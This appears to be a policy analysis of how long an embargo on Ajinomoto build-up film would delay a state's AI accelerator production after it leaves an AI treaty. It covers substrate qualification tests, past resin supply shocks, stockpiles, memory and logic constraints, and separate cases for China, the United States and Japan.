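High-temperature storage shows whether the resin degrades or the copper comes loose. Damp heat lets water into the film while a voltage pulls metal ions through it, which can corrode the copper or grow a conducting path between two lines. Temperature cycling repeatedly strains the joints between materials that expand by different amounts.

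The calendar times for temperature cycling assume one or two cycles an hour. According to EESemi's *Industry-Standard Reliability Tests*, the samples must reach each temperature within 15 minutes and stay there for at least 10, so a full cycle can take 50 minutes. Large packages heat slowly, so their rate will often be closer to one cycle an hour than two.

Each test needs 25 packages from each of three separate batches, and none can fail. The three tests can run at the same time in different chambers, which takes 225 packages, or only about 16 panels at 14 good substrates per panel. Before the damp heat and cycling tests, the samples also go through moisture and heat that imitate soldering, which adds perhaps a week.

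Some companies test for longer than JEDEC requires. AMD's *Temperature Cycling Test* lists 1,039 UltraScale+ programmable chips that each went through about 1,600 cycles without a failure. That is roughly double the minimum for the temperature ranges AMD used.

Hotter chambers can shorten the humidity test. JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* treats 96 hours at 130°C as equal to at least 1,000 hours at 85°C, for parts that become saturated with water within a day. Texas Instruments' *Reliability testing* explains that extra stress usually makes a failure happen sooner without changing its cause. A large package may absorb water too slowly for the 96-hour test, and JEDEC suggests 110°C for packages with solder balls underneath. Water also softens epoxy, so a very hot chamber could break a film that would survive in a data centre.

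JEDEC's tests use loose packages. The joints between the package and its circuit board need separate tests, which can run at the same time.

### Failed rounds and low yields

A round of tests with no failures takes two or three months. Suppose the factory needs five weeks to make the substrates, two to assemble and prepare the packages, and seven to test them. If a round fails, engineers need another three weeks to find the cause and change the process.

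Bad designs often fail early. In the packages Yip and colleagues studied, the underfill cracked within 200 temperature cycles, which takes about four days at two cycles an hour. A failed round might therefore take 11 weeks and a successful one 14. Two failures followed by a success would take 36 weeks, but the packages would be in test chambers for only nine of those weeks.

A government could shorten qualification by testing several versions of a substitute at once. If each version had a one-in-three chance of passing and the results were independent, four versions would give an 80% chance of at least one success. The true chance would be lower, because versions based on the same resin would tend to fail together.

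A factory can pass the tests and still make few good substrates. If it starts at a 20% yield and flaws occur at random, it has to remove 78% of the flaws to reach 70%. If engineers halve the number of flaws every three months, which is a guess, the yield rises to 45% after three months and 67% after six. In the first weeks, the factory would make less than a third as many good substrates as at a 70% yield. The state could still use those substrates, so low yield would slow its programme but not stop it.

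### What a state in a hurry could skip

The commercial approval process is the easiest part to drop. A state could order a chip designer to accept a film that passed its tests, without waiting for the next product launch or a price agreement. It could also test one batch instead of three. JEDEC allows a third of the usual sample for a single expensive component, which would reduce the 225 packages to 75.

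Temperature cycling offers another saving. For solder joints, JEDEC assumes that damage grows with the square of the temperature change, so

equivalent cycles in use = test cycles × (temperature change in test / temperature change in use)²

By this formula, 2,300 cycles between 0 and 100°C equal 14,375 temperature changes of 40°C. JEDEC assumes that a server goes through 44 such changes in 11 years, so the standard test applies the equivalent of more than 300 times as many.

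AI accelerators probably need more of that margin than ordinary servers do, because they cool whenever a training job stops. An accelerator that went through ten 40-degree temperature changes a day for two years would have to survive 7,300 of them. That is equivalent to 1,168 test cycles, which take 24 days at two cycles an hour. With a week of preparation first and the 11-day humidity test run at the same time as the cycling, a state could get a useful answer in four or five weeks and leave the heat-storage test running after that.

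The state could start production before the results arrive. If it planned to make 100,000 accelerators a year, it would make about 11,500 in six weeks, and a failed test could mean scrapping all of them. A safer plan would be to make bare substrates during those weeks and attach the scarce logic chips and memory only after the film passed. A failure would then waste some film, copper and factory time, which cost far less.

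### A fault shared by a whole cluster

Even the full tests can miss defects that affect a small share of packages. When 75 packages are tested and all pass, JEDEC's sampling table gives 90% confidence only that no more than 3.1% of production is defective. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, that could mean 3,100 bad ones. With 25 packages, the limit rises to about 9%.

Spare accelerators can cover scattered failures, but the interruptions still delay training. If 3,000 accelerators failed evenly over a year, a training run that used the whole cluster would be interrupted about every three hours. If restarting and repeating lost work took 15 minutes each time, the run would lose about 9% of its time.

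A slow fault in every package would be much worse. Suppose damp film let copper migrate between neighbouring lines and most packages failed after ten months. Packages across the cluster would begin to fail at about the same time, including any spares already in use. Unused spares and replacements made with the same film would last only another ten months.

A small sample can reveal a fault of this kind if the test runs long enough. If a tenth of packages show the fault by the end of the test, the chance of missing it in a sample of 25 is 7%. If half show it, the chance is almost zero. A state that needs to qualify a substitute quickly should therefore reduce the sample size before it shortens the test.

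The required test time depends on how strongly heat speeds up the fault. In an example JEDEC gives for its operating-life test for chips, 1,000 hours at 125°C can represent nine years at 55°C. If heat speeds up the fault less, the same test represents only 1.4 years, and a test half as long would represent about eight months. Engineers working with a new film would not know at first which case applied.

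The state could limit the damage by using two films, preferably with different resins, and by keeping a few dozen early packages under harsher conditions than those in the cluster. Those packages should fail first, which would give some warning. Ajinomoto's film has been in use for more than 25 years, and no short test can give a substitute the same record.

### Earlier changes and shortages

Ajinomoto's first large customer switched to its film about three years after asking for one. The customer was under no pressure, because it could keep buying insulation from other suppliers. Some of the delay probably came from its practice of changing insulation only for a new processor, which could be dropped in an emergency.

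A harsher test came on 4 July 1993, when an explosion hit Sumitomo Chemical's factory at Niihama, which made about 60% of the world's supply of an epoxy resin for the plastic cases around chips. A Japanese accident record, *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum caused due to foreign material contamination*, traces the blast to contamination in a vessel that recovered solvent. Tech Monitor reported that month that the price of a common memory module had roughly doubled, from $33 to between $65 and $72. Motorola and AMD set up teams to look for other ways to encase their chips.

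The industry covered the shortage with stocks and similar resin from other makers. Tech Monitor reported in August that most companies held one or two months of resin and that Sumitomo had already arranged to buy more than half its usual output from other Japanese producers. That left a gap of at most 30% of world supply. One month's stock would cover that gap for about three months, and two months' stock for nearly seven. Hitachi expected to run out of stock after October.

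Sumitomo restarted production by the end of November, and the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* reported on 1 December that this would prevent the shortage. There is no clear sign that any large chipmaker had switched materials by then.

Replacing that resin was easier than replacing ABF would be, because it was a standard compound that several companies already made. Tech Monitor named Nippon Kayaku, Dainippon Ink and Taiwan's Chang Chun among those raising production, but an analyst still expected shortages of particular grades. Dow Chemical, which had closed its own plant in 1991, wanted Sumitomo to promise to buy five years of output before it would spend $3 million to $5 million on restarting, an obstacle a government could have removed quickly.

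After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, Mitsubishi Gas Chemical suspended supplies of its BT resin laminates, a material much closer to build-up film. These laminates form the body of many phone-chip substrates. *Smart-Phone Suppliers Facing Threat in Disruption of Supply Chain* (Liu, 2011) reported four days after the earthquake that the company held about half the market and Hitachi Chemical another 40%, and that both had major plants in the affected area. One of Taiwan's main substrate makers had only two weeks' stock, and another had only one month's.

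MGC planned to run at a quarter of normal output in early April, mainly for mobile devices, and at full capacity from the beginning of May, according to Evertiq's *MGC starts full production of BT materials in May*. With three weeks of no output and four at a quarter, it would have lost six weeks of normal production. Electronics News' *Mitsubishi’s production of vital electronic chip epoxy resin to resume* adds that the company saw raw materials and electricity as remaining risks. Lee's *Major BT resin producers recovering from Japan earthquake, say IC substrate makers* reported in April that both BT resin producers were recovering faster than expected.

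Some users switched, but only to materials they already knew. An analyst quoted in Semiconductor Digest's *Japan quake hampering package substrate supplies* (2011) put Qualcomm's exposure to BT resin at 30%. Qualcomm used both BT and epoxy laminates, and it said it would rely on spare stock and change its mix of materials (Evertiq, *Qualcomm sees no significant effect on supply chain*).

The damage was modest. DigiTimes reported that the packaging company ASE would postpone some second-quarter shipments to the third quarter, and substrate makers expected April revenue to fall 10%, according to Lee in *Supply of BT resin for IC substrate products remains steady*.

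In both accidents, the plant resumed production before anyone had to qualify an entirely new material, so neither shows how fast the industry could have done it. After a cut-off, the supplier would not resume deliveries. Qualcomm's experience suggests that the best preparation is to use a second film in some products, even if it is slightly worse. A factory that already ran a tenth of its production on another film could shift the rest much faster than one that had to start by testing samples.

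### Timelines for three cases

All the figures in this table are the author's estimates. Each one measures the time from when the government orders factories to prioritise the work until a factory regularly makes large accelerator substrates at a yield of about 50%. The order could come before the government leaves the agreement. The middle figure is a rough median. About one programme in ten might take less time than the fast figure, and about one in ten might take longer than the slow one.

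| Months (fast / middle / slow) | Film already in customer trials | New film | New substrate maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop and screen the film | – | 3 / 6 / 12 | – |
| Tune the process | 1 / 2 / 5 | 2 / 4 / 8 | 4 / 8 / 14 |
| Test packages, reliability tests and real chips | 2 / 4 / 7 | 3 / 5 / 10 | 2 / 4 / 7 |
| Pilot production and ramp | 2 / 3 / 6 | 2 / 3 / 6 | 2 / 4 / 9 |
| **Total** | **5 / 9 / 18** | **10 / 18 / 36** | **8 / 16 / 30** |

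For a film already in trials, the fast case assumes that the factory has nearly finished tuning its process and that the film passes at the first attempt. The middle case allows for one failed round. It also assumes that a government could more than halve the two years that Wazam's laminate needed, which seems reasonable when the factory has no better film available. The slow case applies if the film works in small substrates but cracks or bends too much in large ones, which customer trials on smaller products might not reveal.

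A new film also needs a recipe. Ajinomoto took three years from request to adoption, which matches the slow case. South Korea took two and a half years to qualify its own EUV photoresist after 2019, which falls between the middle and slow cases. Both were commercial programmes whose customers still had another supply. A state might also learn a good deal by analysing ABF, which Ajinomoto could not do in 1996. But modern substrates are far larger and have finer lines, so a film can fail in more ways.

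The estimates for a new substrate maker assume it already has a building, machines and a proven film. Shennan Circuits took less than two years from opening its Guangzhou plant to offering mass production of 20-layer substrates. That is close to the middle case, though its larger packages may be less mature. Fastprint has taken far longer, but it spent part of that time on construction and waiting for customers. A company that still had to build and equip a factory would need at least another year.

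A new film at a new substrate maker would probably take about two years to qualify, somewhat longer than either change alone. The two qualifications could run in parallel, but faults would be harder to trace. A state that had a choice would first try a new film at its most experienced factory.

Smaller packages would shorten all three timelines, perhaps by a few months in the middle cases. A factory could start with packages the size of Nvidia's Hopper and move to larger ones as its yield improved, but the larger packages would need their own tests. JEDEC says a smaller package may need no new qualification if it belongs to a family that has already passed.

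## Would a cut-off delay a buildup, and by how much?

A cut-off in late 2026 would probably not delay a Chinese buildup, because either stocks would last until a Chinese film worked or a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit production first. There is still perhaps a one-in-ten chance that China would have to stop packaging for more than eight months. A cut-off could delay a US buildup by anywhere from zero to about seventeen months, depending on which countries joined the embargo. Japan could not be cut off because it makes the film itself.

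### A simple timing model

Count the months from the day deliveries stop. Let L be the month when logic chips and memory are ready for packaging, S the months of packaging that stocks of film and finished substrates cover, and Q the month when a substitute works in volume. The state starts using its stocks in month L and runs out in month L + S, so packaging stops for

gap = max(0, Q − L − S)

| Case | L | S | Q | Gap (months) |
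|---|---|---|---|---|
| New film, modest stock | 6 | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| Film already in trials, modest stock | 6 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| New film, large stock | 6 | 12 | 18 | 0 |

In the first case, the state starts packaging in month 6, runs out of film in month 10 and waits until month 18. In the second, the substitute is ready a month before the stock runs out. In the third, the stock lasts exactly until the new film arrives.

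Six months is a reasonable L for a state whose chip plants are already running. The research group Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator, and the plants might need another month to change products. The values of Q are the middle estimates for a film in customer trials and for a new film.

The third case is possible if the substrate factory makes the substrates before the chips arrive, which requires already knowing which chip they are for. The film may not last until month 18, since a comparable product keeps for only 12 months at -15°C. But if the film is fresh at the cut-off and the factory works at the planned rate from the first day, it will turn 12 months of film into substrates by month 12, and finished substrates keep.

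Q is also measured from the cut-off, so each month of preparation beforehand shortens it. If a state ordered its factories to start qualifying a film nine months before the state left, Q could be zero.

A substitute arrives gradually. The estimates put Q at the point where a factory reaches a yield of 50%. Lines sized for a 70% yield would then make 71% of the planned output. If engineers halved the number of flaws every three months, they would pass 70% three months later, and the shortfall over those months would total less than half a month's production. Pilot production before Q would roughly make up for that shortfall.

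### When some film still gets through

A cut-off is unlikely to stop every roll. Let f be the share of the planned film supply that continues, through smuggling, exemptions for civilian products, or domestic film that is good enough for smaller packages. By month Q this trickle has supplied f × Q months of packaging, including whatever arrived while the state was waiting for chips. If the state planned to make R accelerators a month, the number missing at Q is

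missing = R × max(0, Q − L − S − f × Q)

The table applies this to the first case, with a plan of a million accelerators a year.

| Supply that continues | Months of output missing | Accelerators missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 667,000 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 517,000 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 367,000 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 217,000 |
| 44% or more | 0 | 0 |

A 10% leak would mean smuggling enough film for about 100,000 accelerators a year. One or two large foreign factories might be able to divert that much, and the leak would shorten the gap by nearly two months.

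China's domestic film supply is harder to estimate. Zhongtai's note in 中金在线 puts the country's self-sufficiency in build-up film below 5%. If China uses 2 million square metres a year, its own producers supply at most 100,000, or about a quarter of what a million large accelerators and their supporting chips need. If it uses only 250,000, they supply at most 12,500, or 3% of that need. Most of this film probably goes into simpler products, where it would free some Ajinomoto film for accelerators.

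The state might still be able to build the missing accelerators later. Logic chips and memory keep in storage, so it could package the backlog once its substitute worked, provided it had spare substrate capacity. If its substrate lines could run 25% above the planned rate, clearing an eight-month backlog would take 32 months.

A cut-off can limit the size of an AI programme, but it can't prevent a first violation of the treaty, because that would take very little film. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 operations, which a thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would pass in about 29 days. Epoch AI rates Huawei's Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100, so about 2,000 of them could pass the limit in the same time. They and their supporting chips would need at most about 760 square metres of film.

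### How many months would stocks cover?

No large substrate maker appears to publish how much film it holds. The nearest evidence comes from the 1993 and 2011 accidents, when companies held two weeks to two months of stock of the affected materials. Film needs a freezer and expires, so factories have less reason to stockpile it.

However, a government could take film from every substrate factory in the country and use it only for accelerators. A month's stock for the whole industry might then supply accelerator production for much longer than a month. The table shows how many months of packaging that stock would cover for a programme of a million large accelerators a year, including their supporting chips.

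| Film held by all Chinese factories | If China uses 250,000 m² a year | 1.4 million m² | 2 million m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of normal use | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 2 months | 1.3 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 11.1 | 15.8 |

If half the film were the wrong grade, these figures would halve. An S of about four months therefore seems reasonable for a state that had not prepared, but the uncertainty about China's film consumption alone means it could be as low as one month or as high as ten.

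Ajinomoto's reported 30% cut in August 2026 is a weak test of these stocks. A factory that lost 30% of its deliveries but kept up full production would draw about one month's supply from its stock between mid-August and early December. No Chinese plant has publicly reported stopping. The factories may have had that much film in their freezers, made fewer PC substrates, or still been receiving older orders at the full rate.

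Inventories also rise and fall with the market. In June 2022 the Taipei Times reported that electronics assemblers held record inventories and that analysts therefore expected substrate makers' earnings growth to weaken. As late as August 2025, the Taiwanese substrate maker Kinsus said that supply exceeded demand, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged ABF substrate*. A year later, Song reported that Ajinomoto's lines were virtually full. A state that left during a slump would have more stock in its factories and more willing sellers than one that left in late 2026.

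A government that planned its exit could stockpile much more beforehand. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last few months of 2024, before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for one to two million Ascend accelerators. Huawei made 800,000 in 2025, so the stock could cover 15 to 30 months of production at that rate.

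Dutch controls on the more advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines similarly left Chinese firms about two years to stock up, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute estimates that they bought close to 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone, for $5 billion to $7 billion.

Stockpiling film would cost far less. Based on the available price estimates, enough film for a million large accelerators and their supporting chips would cost $19 million to $110 million. But film has a limited shelf life, and Ajinomoto knows what each customer normally buys, so it could notice unusually large orders.

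Finished substrates avoid the first problem, but each fits only one package design. Huawei plans a new Ascend generation in 2027 and another in 2028, so substrates bought for one chip could soon be out of date. Huawei had a similar problem with its memory stockpile, most of which was an older type that does not fit the version of the 950 with high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to put the remainder into the older 910C.

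A state could accept that and keep making an old chip. Huawei's roadmap shows performance roughly doubling with each generation, so an accelerator one generation behind would do about half as much work. A government set on leaving could insure against a cut-off cheaply. At $400 each, a million substrates would cost $400 million, about 2% of the value of a million accelerators at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes for the 950.

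### Does memory or logic run out first?

If a shortage of memory limits output to a share m of the plan, the state needs only m × (Q − L) months of film. In the first case, memory for only a third of the planned accelerators would cut the film needed from 12 months' worth to four. The stock covers that, so the cut-off would add no delay until memory production improved.

China seems close to that position. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, using memory from several sources.

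| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. Domestic HBM would then support only 240,000 accelerators a year at the 2026 rate, or about 310,000 if the government also counted the HBM that goes to Huawei's Chinese competitors.

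Even this may be too high. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that HBM3 from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was still in testing and that mass production in 2026 looked unlikely. TrendForce later relayed a report that CXMT had begun small-scale production of HBM3E, a newer type, and planned a large expansion in 2027. TrendForce also reports that the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR rose from around RMB 60,000 at the start of the year to more than RMB 80,000. The increase shows that Huawei's chips are scarce, but not which part is limiting supply.

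The memory shortage may not last. Epoch AI uses forecasts in which CXMT starts 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Assuming a five-month lag between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator, accelerators finished in 2027 would use about four times as many wafers as those finished in 2026. The wafers available for 2027 would be enough for roughly 1.3 million accelerators with 96 gigabytes of memory each, or 900,000 with 144. Film could therefore become the tighter limit during 2027 if China has not qualified a substitute by then.

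The 950PR does not use HBM, which complicates this further. It has the same logic chips as the 950DT but only 40% of the memory bandwidth, so it is slower at work that constantly moves data. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a query, when the model reads the prompt. If the state would accept such chips, 310,000 accelerators with HBM and 750,000 without would come to more than a million a year. Memory would then no longer limit a million-unit plan, and the first case would again produce an eight-month gap.

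Logic dies look like less of a constraint than HBM. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projects that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Each Ascend 950 needs two logic dies, and a wafer holds about 140 of that size. At a 20% yield, the lowest figure the American Enterprise Institute cites for SMIC's newest process, 20,000 of those wafers a month would still provide enough dies for about 3.4 million accelerators a year.

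Huawei's own target is lower, at 1.6 million logic dies in 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute. That is enough for 800,000 accelerators, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of 1.07 million Ascend 950s would need 2.1 million dies. One of these figures is probably wrong, or some dies come from stock. If 800,000 is the true limit, logic die supply would constrain a million-unit plan slightly, but HBM supply would constrain it much more.

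After a withdrawal, logic output might also fall. The American Enterprise Institute says that SMIC's lithography machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does the work in China. The remaining members would presumably stop those visits on the same day they cut off the film. If the machines began to fail in the second half of the first year, SMIC would be making fewer chips just as the film ran short.

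Packaging itself could be slower than either. The American Enterprise Institute counts it among China's main bottlenecks, alongside logic and memory, and Epoch AI treats its figures as upper bounds in case packaging or logic limits production first.

### China

China's best chance of avoiding a gap is a film that already exists. Zhongtai says that two such films, Wazam's CBF and Niufeisi's NBF, have entered small-batch supply. That is earlier than Wazam's progress on its low-expansion laminate suggested, and it makes a Q of about nine months more believable. If those batches are for small substrates, though, the hardest tests are still to come.

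The middle estimate for a film at this stage is 9 months, with about a one-in-ten chance of more than 18. A lognormal curve, in which taking more than twice the middle time is as likely as taking less than half of it, fits those figures. Another lognormal curve, with a middle value of 18 months, fits the estimates for a new film. The results below combine these curves with different waiting times and stocks.

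| Substitute | L + S (months) | Chance of a gap | Median gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film in trials | 7 | 68% | 2 months | 4.0 months |
| Film in trials | 10 | 42% | None | 2.4 months |
| Film in trials | 18 | 10% | None | 0.6 months |
| New film | 10 | 86% | 8 months | 11 months |
| New film | 18 | 50% | None | 5.7 months |

The second row is the best guess for what would happen if China left suddenly in late 2026, though it does not yet account for memory. At Huawei's estimated output for the year, 2.4 months of production equals about 180,000 H100s.

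If HBM supply limited output to 310,000 accelerators a year, a four-month stock of film would last nearly thirteen months, and the chance of a gap would fall to about 9%. If the government made 950PRs as well, the chance would go back up to about 42%. For a mixed programme, it would be somewhere in between.

The size of Huawei's packages also favours China, at least for now. The two logic dies in the 950 have a combined area of about 800 square millimetres, similar to the single die in Nvidia's Hopper. The package may therefore be closer to Hopper's size than Blackwell's, which would make a new film easier to qualify.

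Later Ascends will probably need larger packages. SMIC's next process increases transistor density by only about 20%, while Huawei wants the 970 to be four times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain has to come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both. A state restricted to small substrates could keep making chips like the 950 but would struggle to build the 970. By 2028 a film embargo might therefore reduce the performance of Chinese accelerators more than their number.

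China also needs factories that can make the substrates. If Huawei's current substrates come from abroad, China would have to qualify a domestic substrate maker, which takes 16 months in the middle estimate. Subtracting ten months for waiting and stock leaves a gap of six months, even if the film worked.

### The United States

The United States leads in accelerators but has almost no factories for their substrates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, with as much computing power as 23 million H100s. Asian factories package most of these accelerators, so most of the stocks of film and substrates are in Asia.

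In the first case, Japan alone would refuse to help, while Taiwan and South Korea kept supplying logic chips and memory. Japan would have to stop film deliveries to Taiwanese and South Korean substrate makers, or persuade those makers not to make substrates for American chips. Accelerator production would already be running, so L would be zero. With one month of stock, the gap would be 8 months if a Taiwanese film in trials worked and 17 months if the makers needed a new film. At 2026 rates, that is between 3.9 and 8.4 million accelerators, by far the largest effect of any of these cases.

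This would do Japan serious harm. Taiwan and South Korea would lose much of their chip industries' output, along with products that have nothing to do with AI, so their governments would be more likely to join an embargo on the United States or oppose Japan than to stay neutral.

If all three joined the embargo, film would matter much less. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make HBM. TSMC has a factory in Arizona, but Micron makes its HBM mainly in Asia. Moving HBM production and packaging to the United States might take two to three years.

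Setting up an American supply of substrates from nothing would take about three years, one to build and equip a factory and two to qualify a new film there. If L is 24 to 36 months, Q is 36 months and there is no stock, the film and substrates would add between zero and 12 months of delay. A wider embargo would harm the American programme more overall, but less of the delay would come from film.

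Stopping new production for a year would slow the growth of American computing power, but the United States would keep its large stock of existing chips. Nvidia's 2026 chip sales alone amount to as much computing power as Huawei would produce in 26 years at its 2026 rate.

### Japan

If Japan withdrew, its Q for film would be zero. It also has the substrate makers Ibiden and Shinko and most of the world's low-expansion glass cloth, so it could make substrates for far more accelerators than it could supply chips for.

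Japan's delay would come from logic and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten list no Japanese company among those controlling advanced logic, HBM, packaging and EUV lithography. Rapidus, a state-backed chipmaker in Hokkaido, aims to start volume production of advanced chips in fiscal 2027, but it depends on ASML's machines and would have little experience of making large dies. Japan could seize Micron's memory plant in Hiroshima, but it would then lose Micron's help. An L of two years or more seems likely.

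Japan could also stop exporting film to the other members. They would have running accelerator lines (L = 0), about a month of stock (S = 1) and no qualified substitute (Q = 18), so they would lose 17 months of output. Existing trials at foreign factories could shorten that. The loss would be easier to bear if the agreement already restricted AI chips, but the ban would also stop production of ordinary processors and network chips. The other governments would have good reason to fear such a ban, and it might deter them from punishing Japan at all.

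### How strong is the case that film matters?

One argument for a serious delay is that the film is hard to copy. Zhongtai says that makers must sort the silica filler to within half a micrometre, and that the slot used to coat the film needs a smoother finish than Chinese equipment can yet achieve. It believes only Ajinomoto and Sekisui have balanced all the film's properties. If that is right, the films now made in small batches might work in PC processors but fail in a large accelerator, and Q would be 18 months or more.

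Sekisui's success also weakens this argument. The broker Zhongtai says Sekisui supplies film for high-end substrates at scale to makers including Toppan and Nan Ya PCB, though other brokers credit it with less. An embargo would cover Sekisui too, but its sales show that a second company can make a film that does the same job as ABF. If Nan Ya has also used the film at its Kunshan plant, some engineers in China already know how to switch a line from one film to another.

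Supporters of an embargo can also point out that the industry has little spare capacity. Wang reported that buyers have reserved substrate capacity through 2028, and an analyst quoted in 蘇's *ABF、CCL供需缺口擴大！5檔獲利上修 美國BIS新管制添變數* (2026) expects shortfalls of 18% and 20% in substrates and circuit-board laminates in 2027 and 2028. Goldman Sachs expects a much larger substrate shortfall, of up to 51% in 2028, according to SETN's *甩洗產地陰霾！欣興、南電、景碩全成千金股* (2026).

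These forecasts are only partly relevant to a cut-off, because they compare supply with rapidly growing world demand, while a state with its own substrate factories needs only film. Ajinomoto forecasts that it can make enough film until 2030. A shortage makes it harder to buy extra film before leaving, so it may reduce S by a few months, but it doesn't affect how quickly a Chinese film passes its tests.

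The shortage also partly helps the state, because each month of rationing gives Chinese factories more practice with other films, which shortens Q for a later embargo.

The opposing argument, that film hardly matters, relies partly on diverting film from PCs. Although PCs now use only 20% of Ajinomoto's film, the amount used for everything other than AI would grow from 9.9 million square metres in 2024 to 13.2 million in 2028 if Zhongtai's forecast is right. Zhongtai expects total demand to rise from 14.2 million to 41.2 million square metres over that period, and AI's share to rise from 30% to 68%. A state would then have more ordinary film to divert in 2028 than in 2024, unless rationing gave that film to AI customers elsewhere.

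Diverting film from PC makers is more limited, because a complete cut-off stops their deliveries too. The state could then take only the film already in their freezers. It could keep diverting film month after month only if the embargo exempted civilian products.

In late 2026, a cut-off would probably not delay China's buildup for long, mainly because HBM is so scarce and two domestic films have reached customers. A long delay would become more likely if CXMT expanded as planned and those films failed in large packages. Both could easily happen together in 2027 or 2028, since Chinese accelerator makers will want larger packages as soon as they have more memory.

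### Which inputs matter most?

The table changes one input at a time from the first case, which has an eight-month gap. The ranges reflect the evidence for each input, so the ranges are not equally likely.

| Input | Favourable to the state | Gap | Unfavourable to the state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a working substitute (Q) | 5 months | 0 | 36 months | 26 months |
| Wait for chips and memory (L) | 24 months | 0 | 0 months | 14 months |
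| Stock (S) | 12 months | 0 | 1 month | 11 months |
| Film that still arrives (f) | 30% | 2.6 months | None | 8 months |
| Memory, as a share of the plan | 31% | 0 | 100% | 8 months |

A long wait for chips or memory is "favourable" only in that it shortens the gap caused by film, because the state would still be waiting for the chips or memory.

Q has the widest range and the weakest evidence. Nobody outside the companies involved knows how the Chinese films behave in a substrate 80 or 100 millimetres across. One set of test results at that size would narrow the estimate more than any further study of Ajinomoto's market share.

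The remaining members could influence S more easily. They could refuse unusually large film orders while the agreement was still in force, or ask Ajinomoto to report them. Cutting S from twelve months to four would restore an eight-month gap in the third case, with little effect on honest customers.

The inputs also tend to be correlated. A government that planned its exit would buy film, store finished substrates and start qualifying a substitute film before deliveries stopped. With nine months of preparation, a substitute in trials and a few months of stock, its gap would almost certainly be zero. A film embargo would be most likely to work against a government that left suddenly, during a political crisis, because it would have made none of these preparations.
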